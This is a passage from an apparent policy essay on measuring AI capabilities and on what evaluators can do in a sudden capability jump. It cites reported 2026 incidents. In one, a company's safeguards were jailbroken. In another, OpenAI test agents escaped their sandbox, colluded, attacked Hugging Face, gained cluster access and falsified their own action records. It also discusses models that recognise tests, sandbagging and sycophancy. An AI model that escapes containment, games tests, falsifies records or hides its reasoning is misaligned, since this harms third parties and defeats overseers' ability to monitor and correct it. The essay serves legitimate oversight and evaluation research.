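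Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its odds of success are four to one on the short tasks and one to four on the long ones, so the task length at which it would succeed half the time is halfway between two and 32 hours on a logarithmic scale. That gives a time horizon of eight hours, which is four times two and a quarter of 32.

Now suppose the test has only five 32-hour tasks, so a 20% success rate means the model completed one. If it completes one more, its success rate rises to 40% and its time horizon jumps from 8 hours to 17.

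METR has had this problem with real models. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to 13 months of progress at the current doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had already increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 in January 2026.

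The trend in time horizons is much more certain than any one model's score. Tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's score and leaves the trend's slope roughly unchanged. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled every 207 days, with an interval of only 166 to 240 days.

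Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR added one last model to it in May, then published a new version with longer tasks in November. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could now handle tasks of up to 27 hours if a computer could check the answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They did worse where success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reported, for example, that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

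### AISI's revisions

AISI uses the same method for hacking tasks, but reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

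For a model two doublings from a dangerous level, the first revision alone cuts the warning time from 16 months to just over nine.

AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any single model, and leaving one out kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That supports the past trend, but the check couldn't show that the trend was about to change. AISI's longest tasks were also too few and too easy. Only six took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test couldn't put a sensible upper limit on its ability.

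Other groups have reached similar figures with their own tasks. AISI calculated from METR's results that software time horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. This agreement is good evidence that the growth is real, but weaker evidence that time horizons are the right unit, because all three groups used the same basic method and would share its faults.

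### Measurement as part of an agreement

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI development if necessary. Shared measurement is one of those tools. IFP's plan for the "day after" explosive growth also needs shared measurement, because someone has to define the risk threshold that would trigger the plan.

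Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people
- measures to pace the frontier of AI.

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

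A rule like this could help even if nobody foresaw the danger, because it would slow takeoff. Suppose it takes five generations of models to get from human-level AI research to far beyond it. Five 75-day waits add up to just over a year, so a takeoff that might have taken weeks would become a moderate-speed one, at least among developers that obeyed. With 14-day waits, the minimum would be only ten weeks.

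Someone would have to decide which models count as new, though. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that did noticeably better than the first, without a new public release. If the law relied on names or release dates, a developer could keep improving one model and never have to wait. A rule based on ability would close that loophole if testers could detect the improvement. They can measure it more precisely by running both versions on the same tasks than by estimating each one's time horizon separately.

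Another problem is that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" doesn't specify what to do when the result is uncertain. As Cotra explains, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's interval for the speed-up was roughly 1.3 to 3, so the threshold was well inside it. Better data might eventually have settled the matter, but a rule for uncertain results could have settled it immediately.

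Suppose an agreement forbids AI models with time horizons above 24 hours. If the limit applies once the top of a model's confidence interval passes 24 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 already exceeds it, with a central estimate of 12 hours. If the limit applies only once the bottom of the interval passes 24 hours, a model with an equally wide interval would need a central estimate of about 54 hours to exceed it. At the current pace, that would happen almost eight months later. The choice between these rules matters at least as much as the number 24, and the parties would find it much easier to make before a particular model was in dispute.

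Other countries would have to accept the measurement too. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. China is unlikely to trust a score that an American non-profit calculated from redacted data. This is a reason to develop the science with researchers from several countries before anyone negotiates over the results.

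### Which units would survive a jump

In a fast takeoff, the time horizon would probably fail as a measure because evaluators would run out of tasks long enough to test the models. If the time horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every two weeks, it would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in a little over five weeks. Timing four people on each of 30 tasks of that length would take about 20,000 hours, eight times as much as all the human work in METR's original study. Evaluators would therefore have to finish the timing before takeoff began.

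They could save time by estimating how long tasks take people. METR already uses experts' estimates for the 29% of tasks in its 2026 set that lacked a valid human time, and AISI does so for more than half of its hacking tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from models' performance, so that each new benchmark doesn't need its own study of people. But this works only if the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI stays the same. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, see no reason to assume that it would for tasks longer than those in METR's set.

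An advantage of pretraining loss is that nobody needs to write or time tasks to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to go below a given loss until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a good candidate for one such measure. The decline in loss has also sped up recently. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

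A developer could get round a loss limit fairly easily. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a jump in capability from that stage of training would go unnoticed. Lorica adds that a limit would encourage developers to rely on that stage more. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a cruder trick in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be safely within the limit. Nobody knows how low loss can go, so it is also hard to say what a further fall would mean. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger system.

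The parties could measure what goes into AI research instead. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and let auditors check what share of it goes towards making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is far more precise than any current measure of capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes the allocation of computing power, along with how much AI research is automated and how well people oversee AI agents.

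Auditors could keep counting chips and hours however fast models improved, but this unit would gradually stop measuring what the parties intended. A cut from 66% to 20% leaves a company with less than a third of its former computing power for this research. If its methods became 3.3 times as efficient, it would be back to its old pace. Efficiency gains of that size would be expected in a takeoff driven by better software.

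An agreement could combine a limit on computing power with tests of what AI systems can do. The limit would be easy to verify, and the tests might show that the limit no longer restrained progress. A developer would also find it harder to cheat on both than on either one alone.

### The objection that ability has no scale

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody can properly say whether AI is improving exponentially, or whether a new model is a big leap, because AI ability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, every unit represents the same increase, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmarks and time horizons measure things related to ability, so they could exaggerate some differences in ability and understate others.

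Nguyen and Fithian found that the tasks in METR's data that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But when they calculated models' ability without converting it to human time, the scores almost exactly matched METR's chart after rescaling. METR therefore seems to be measuring something consistent, even if hours are sometimes a misleading unit for it.

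The size of the numbers may also mean less outside the test than it seems to. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from whose work is timed, since maintainers working on familiar code are much faster than contractors. An agreement that set its limit in hours would therefore need to specify whose working time those hours measure.

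Lewis's argument weakens some rules more than others. A rule about the speed of progress, such as Anthropic's "twice as fast", needs units of equal size, because otherwise progress could appear to speed up just because a model had reached a stretched part of the scale. No scale is needed for a rule triggered by a specific ability, such as attacking a simulated company network from start to finish without help. Agreements should therefore rely on specific abilities where possible, and treat rates of progress as a reason to investigate.

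### Methods last longer than scales

The record so far suggests that governments should invest in methods and reporting standards, and expect to replace any particular scale. METR's original tasks were useful for little more than a year, but the method behind them is still in use. AISI and Lyptus could apply it to hacking without METR's tasks. The method won't suit every skill, though. Nguyen and Fithian note that in video understanding, METR found only a weak link between how long tasks take people and how well AI does on them.

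Reporting standards should last longer still, because they don't depend on how capable the models are. Evaluators can always report how many tokens they allowed, which version of the model they tested, how they obtained the human times, how wide the error is, and whether the developer removed anything. A sceptic can then work out whether two results are comparable, even if both tests are new.

An agreement could specify a procedure for updating its test instead of naming a fixed one. Governments similarly tie pensions to a price index, and statisticians regularly change the goods in it, comparing the old and new baskets to keep the series continuous. AI evaluators could run the same models on old and new tasks before retiring the old ones. This works well if progress is slow enough for the two sets to overlap. In a takeoff of days, models might go from failing most of the new tasks to completing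 all of them before anyone had linked the old and new scores.

The parties could prepare for that by agreeing to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it completes nearly all the longest tasks, until someone builds a harder test. They wouldn't need to invent a new measurement in an emergency, and developers would have a reason to help pay for harder tests beforehand. This rule would sometimes stop models that weren't dangerous. If it had covered AISI's hacking tasks, Mythos Preview would have triggered it in the spring of 2026.

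## What capacity offers when there is no warning

Measurements agreed on beforehand help in a sudden jump only if someone can still use them after it begins. In the earlier model of three takeoff speeds, existing capacity had a value of 10 in a fast takeoff and 100 in a slow one for uses that don't depend on warning. The 10 was a guess. Two thought experiments and two real emergencies from the summer of 2026 help show whether it was reasonable.

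### Two jumps

In both thought experiments, the best models' time horizon doubles six times, from 27 hours to about 1,700 hours, or roughly ten months of full-time human work. At the current pace, this would take almost 22 months. It takes six weeks in the first experiment, where the time horizon doubles every week, and three days in the second, where it doubles every twelve hours.

Nobody sees either jump coming. The developer and the outside evaluators notice only after the first doubling, which leaves five weeks in one case and two and a half days in the other. The evaluators already have staff, tests and an access agreement, and could try to use them in six ways:

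- finding out what the new system can do
- checking safeguards that the developer has repaired
- investigating incidents
- giving governments and rival developers a shared account of the facts
- moving to other work, such as monitoring AI systems or helping people defend against them
- relying on safeguards that evaluators helped to improve in earlier years.

No government has faced a jump like either of these. The closest real test came in June 2026, when the US government forced a leading model off the market and then had to decide whether to let it back on.

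### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

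According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

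Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that the government heard about the problem almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

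Accounts of the next day conflict. A source at Anthropic said that officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

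The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's employees, and the company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials could check who would be using it.

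Fable 5 had to wait until Anthropic repaired its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique that Amazon reported in more than 99% of attempts, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often than before. CAISI tested the new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### What the tests decided

CAISI's testing probably helped to end the suspension. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic put more weight on the company's promises. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate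 on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. A good test result may have been essential, or officials may have already wanted to end the dispute and used the result to justify doing so.

Evidence that testing guided the decision to impose the controls is harder to find. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the 12 June order either went against the view of the government's own testers or came before the government had their result.

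Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting that verdict, and even very strong safeguards may not be enough. Outsiders would struggle to check what CAISI concluded. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

The government says it did rely on an evaluation. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. We Got This Covered also reported, second-hand, that a White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

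These statements could all be true. The NSA might have confirmed that the technique worked while CAISI considered the safeguards strong overall. An official could not tell from either finding how much more dangerous the flaw made Fable 5 than the models attackers could already use.

To find that out, someone had to give other models the same tasks. Anthropic did this and found that several weaker models could identify the same software weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a weakness, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. The company had already said on the evening of 12 June that other public models could find the weaknesses, so at least a rough version of the comparison took only hours. Government testers with Amazon's report could probably have run the comparison before the letter went out. They could also have checked officials' claim to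 Fox Business that the technique opened up Mythos's full hacking ability.

Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Moussouris told Axios within a day that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. She gave a quick outside expert opinion, but Anthropic had chosen her and the government had no reason to defer to her.

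Even a good comparison might not have settled the matter, because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on added ability. If the two sides had written such a scale in May, which they could have done, they would still have argued on 12 June, but about something a tester could check that afternoon.

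### The attack on Hugging Face

The second emergency began in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and some of these agents found ways to contact one another and get online. Hundreds then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

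The agents were trying to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they had already worked out how to produce the flags. They believed that OpenAI's scoring system would also read their records to see how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for information about the scorer. The scorer did not read the records, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

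OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several early signs that the company missed. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage and the company opened a security investigation, but the people leading it did not realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing.

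The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack a day later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI already had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not been running them on these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and a day is enough time for two doublings in the three-day thought experiment.

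### METR's investigation

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, ten days after its alarm. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, started work at its offices that evening. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

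Before the investigation, people had thought that one or two agents were responsible for the incident, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents divided up work on a large scale, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

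They also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR estimates that about 7% of the records it examined contained false entries. All the false entries it found were small experiments and easy to spot.

The team gave OpenAI a first report within a week of arriving, about 17 days after the alarm. The public version came out on 26 August, 38 days after the alarm, and the extra time made it much better. At first METR had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it received nearly 1,200, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

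Three people could not read all this themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. It wrote well over a thousand pages. It also made errors that took METR some time to notice, and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had lied, though the team saw no sign of this. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI increased tenfold the speed at which METR could use the model. That was generous, but an investigation that relies on a developer's AI can go only as fast as the developer allows.

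OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's fixes would work, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says the text mentions any omission that is important to its conclusions. METR disclosed that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

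During a takeoff, the excluded questions would matter most, because people would urgently want to know whether the next model was likely to do the same thing. METR had proposed in July that a full investigation should cover causes and planned fixes. The Decoder reported that METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months.

### Which uses survive

The table applies these experiences to the two jumps.

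| Use | Six-week jump | Three-day jump | Needs a cooperative developer? | Needs a model that doesn't game its tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the system can do | Works roughly | Works for a few prepared questions | Yes | Yes, especially if it scores badly |
| Checking repaired safeguards | Works if the developer stops changing the model | Works only for known flaws | Yes | Less so if the danger is human misuse |
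| Investigating incidents | Gives first findings | Fails | Yes | Partly, because it could falsify records |
| Sharing an account of the facts | Works if people have agreed on methods | Works only as a prearranged signal | Yes, unless evaluators can report freely | Yes |
| Moving evaluators to other work | Works | Works for those already trained | For monitoring, but not for outside defence | For monitoring, but not for outside defence |
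| Earlier improvements to safeguards | Still help, but may be outgrown | Still help, but may be outgrown | Only beforehand | Partly, because it could have made them look better than they are |

**Finding out what the system can do.** In the six-week jump, the result of a week-long test is out of date by the time it arrives, but it still shows the minimum the system can do. In the three-day jump, even establishing that minimum is difficult, since some of OpenAI's agents ran for several days on a single task. Evaluators would need a few short tests of specific abilities, such as breaking into a company network, to tell officials what to protect first.

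Evaluators could learn little from a low score if the model might be holding back. They could trust a high score more because an ability is hard to fake, although the July agents were trying to fake one. Evaluators would also have no experience of the model in ordinary use. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the model's misbehaviour was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

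**Checking repaired safeguards.** The June repair and the talks around it took 18 days. In the six-week jump, a developer's best model would become about six times as capable in those 18 days, so the repair would fit a model that was no longer the developer's best. The June repair worked because the underlying model stayed the same, and a repair could work in a takeoff if the developer froze the model first.

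In three days, evaluators could rerun a known attack but would have little time to search for new ones. Even 2,000 hours of searching would take 80 people working ten hours a day until the jump was over. Fable 5's safeguards were tested for thousands of hours before release, and Amazon still found a gap within about two days.

**Investigating incidents.** If METR's investigation had started during the six-week jump, as soon as someone noticed it, OpenAI would have had the first findings 18 days before the jump ended, and the public report would have come out three days after it ended. OpenAI and METR could save up to ten days by agreeing now on the terms for the next investigation, including who may see the records and what the investigators may publish.

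Three days is too short for a proper investigation. People could try to establish which system was responsible and whether it was still active, which took OpenAI a day in July. They could also preserve the records for later.

**Trusted evaluators could give governments and developers a shared account of the facts.** In June, Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from what appears to have been the same report from Amazon. A tester that both trusted, using a scale both had accepted, could probably have given them a common starting point within a few days. That would be fast enough for a six-week jump, during which governments and rival developers might be deciding whether to slow their research. A three-day jump would only leave time for a prearranged signal, such as "the model has passed this test", and everyone who received it would already need to know what they were going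 to do. OpenAI's control over METR's text suggests that developers won't readily let evaluators send such a signal without asking first.

**Moving evaluators to other work.** After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security and safety. It also introduced a rule that people on duty should respond to the most severe alerts from its monitoring systems by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An evaluator who has spent years reading records of models cheating would be well suited to this job, and could still help during a three-day jump because each decision takes minutes. Working twelve-hour shifts, the 33 people that CAISI can currently afford could staff 16 such posts around the clock. But they would need accounts at the company and practice with its systems beforehand.

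Evaluators could also help banks, hospitals and power companies protect themselves. They wouldn't need the developer's permission, and it wouldn't matter much whether the model games its tests. In six weeks they could help find and fix some weaknesses, but in three days they could do little more than advise on what to disconnect.

Improvements made to safeguards before a three-day jump take no time once the jump has begun, so they probably account for most of what evaluation capacity could offer. These improvements can be large. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. In August it also required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

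Evaluation capacity deserves only part of the credit for such improvements. AISI has found flaws that developers then had a chance to fix, and METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI discovered the hundredfold difference by itself. Improvements may also fail against a much stronger model, and by the end of either jump the best models would be 64 times as capable as at the start, at least by time horizon. OpenAI had tested the environment that was supposed to contain its agents in July, but they got out by using flaws that nobody knew about. The safeguards most likely to last don't depend on outwitting the model, such as giving it fewer connections to the outside world or making clear who may stop a test without asking anyone.

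For the six-week jump, a value of 10 out of 100 looks too low as long as developers cooperate, because most of the uses still work in some form. For the three-day jump, 10 looks too high unless earlier improvements turn out to be very durable. In the earlier model, building now cost 5 more than building later, so if capacity were worth only 3 in a three-day jump, a government that knew such a jump was coming should not build it, even if there were no danger of false reassurance. It is therefore plausible that capacity would be worth building if we knew takeoff would take weeks, but doubtful if we knew it would take days.

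### How far the two cases apply

Both cases were easier to handle than a takeoff would be. AI progress continued at its usual pace while people dealt with them. In June the underlying model didn't change, and in July OpenAI could shut down the tests and lock the main model away before METR arrived. Investigators had a fixed set of events to study, although OpenAI's understanding of them kept changing.

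They also involved one company at a time. METR needed three people for its July investigation, and very few others have both the skills and the trust of developers. If three developers had similar incidents in the same week, some would probably have to wait. Simultaneous incidents are quite likely in a takeoff, because the leading companies use similar methods and their models are often only a few months apart.

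Both companies also had good reasons to cooperate. Anthropic was losing sales every day and wanted CAISI to find that its repair worked. OpenAI had to explain to the public why its agents had attacked another company. A developer that was pulling ahead of its rivals, and whose problem was still secret, would gain much less from letting outsiders in. The two cases are good evidence that evaluators can be useful to a company that needs their approval, but they provide little evidence about companies that don't need it.

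The biggest difference is that the July agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control. Some refused to join the attack, and the others discussed their plans in reasoning that investigators could later read. An AI system trying to escape human control would have a motive to hide its reasoning and corrupt the records before anyone looked at them. The false entries METR found were crude, but the agents had been working on the problem for only a few days. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, and METR could not rule out that they had altered some of the messages it relied on.

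In that situation most of the six uses would fail together, because nearly all of them rely on records, tests or cooperation that the system could undermine. People would have to depend on the safeguards already in place and on still being able to switch the system off. Evaluators can test an off switch in advance, and it would be sensible to do so while models are still too weak to interfere.

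## False reassurance

Testing an off switch while models are weak is sensible, but a successful test could also lead people to build something they would otherwise have left alone. False reassurance means that people are less cautious because a system passed a test than they would have been without the test. A test that misses a serious danger does harm only if someone takes a risk because of the result. If everyone acts as they would have anyway, the test was uninformative and wasted some money.

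Good test results falsely reassured OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) that could have confirmed their doubts. It launched the update because of the good results and began withdrawing it three days later. If the testers' doubts had been the only evidence, OpenAI might well have waited.

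Tests also missed a problem in 2026, but this time the developer had kept other precautions in place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI had allowed only limited internal use and was monitoring that use, so it could pause access and write new tests.

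Tests sometimes make developers more careful. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Without those tests, the companies would presumably have released the models with weaker safeguards.

Supporters of outside evaluation can also point out that developers would reassure the public anyway. Without METR, people would have had only Anthropic's own account of how much AI had sped up its research. *h* in the earlier numerical model should therefore include only the harm from the confidence that outside evaluators add. That makes *h* smaller, but perhaps not by much, because people already discount what a company says about its own product. They trust a government institute more, so they are more likely to act on its mistakes.

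### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that breaks into a test network can do so under those conditions, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

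The best example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. It succeeded with 5% of them. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it succeeded with 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had taken the 5% as a measure of the danger would have badly underestimated it.

In a companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind the step from "it failed the test" to "it is safe":

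- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that can't do the test task can't do the dangerous task either.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

Predicting the next model's abilities requires another seven assumptions. One is that milder warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and another is that the gap will be long enough for someone to notice the signs. A sudden jump in ability could easily make both assumptions false.

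The assumptions are easier to defend when the worry is human misuse. Evaluators then only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. They might have that advantage if the developer gives them a version without safeguards and attackers have to use the public one. They lose it if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. An AI system acting by itself is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out.

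Later evidence mostly supports this argument. AISI, for example, could not put an upper limit on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", where pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

Barnett and Thiergart seem somewhat too sceptical about forecasting. Evaluators could use the steady trend in METR's time horizons to predict roughly how capable the next model would be, though not which specific abilities it would have, as AISI found with hacking in 2026.

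How hard the testers tried also matters. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed attempt is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. That is true of an afternoon's work, but much less true of several months' work by experts with better tools than any likely attacker. Failure after more effort can't prove that a model is safe, but it can make it less likely that the model is dangerous.

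### Models that recognise tests

Putting more effort into an evaluation helps less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time, and the strongest about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

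This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked to, but not that they behave differently as a result. There is some evidence that they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test. Some of the good behaviour in those tests was therefore probably a response to being tested. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour, because a model may behave badly in a simulation that it knows has no real consequences.

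How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is claiming. A model that completed a dangerous task can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often a model misbehaves is less secure. Vishwarupe and colleagues worry most about claims that the rate of bad behaviour is below some limit, because the real rate can be above it. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in ordinary use.

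Running the same test more often doesn't solve this problem, because every extra run still measures behaviour in tests. Evaluators have to compare that behaviour with behaviour in settings that closely resemble ordinary use. For some tasks they can't build such a setting, and Vishwarupe and colleagues think evaluators should then report that the question is unresolved.

### How much a pass should reassure people

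Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 80 of those pass. Of the 800 safe models, 760 pass. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing is therefore

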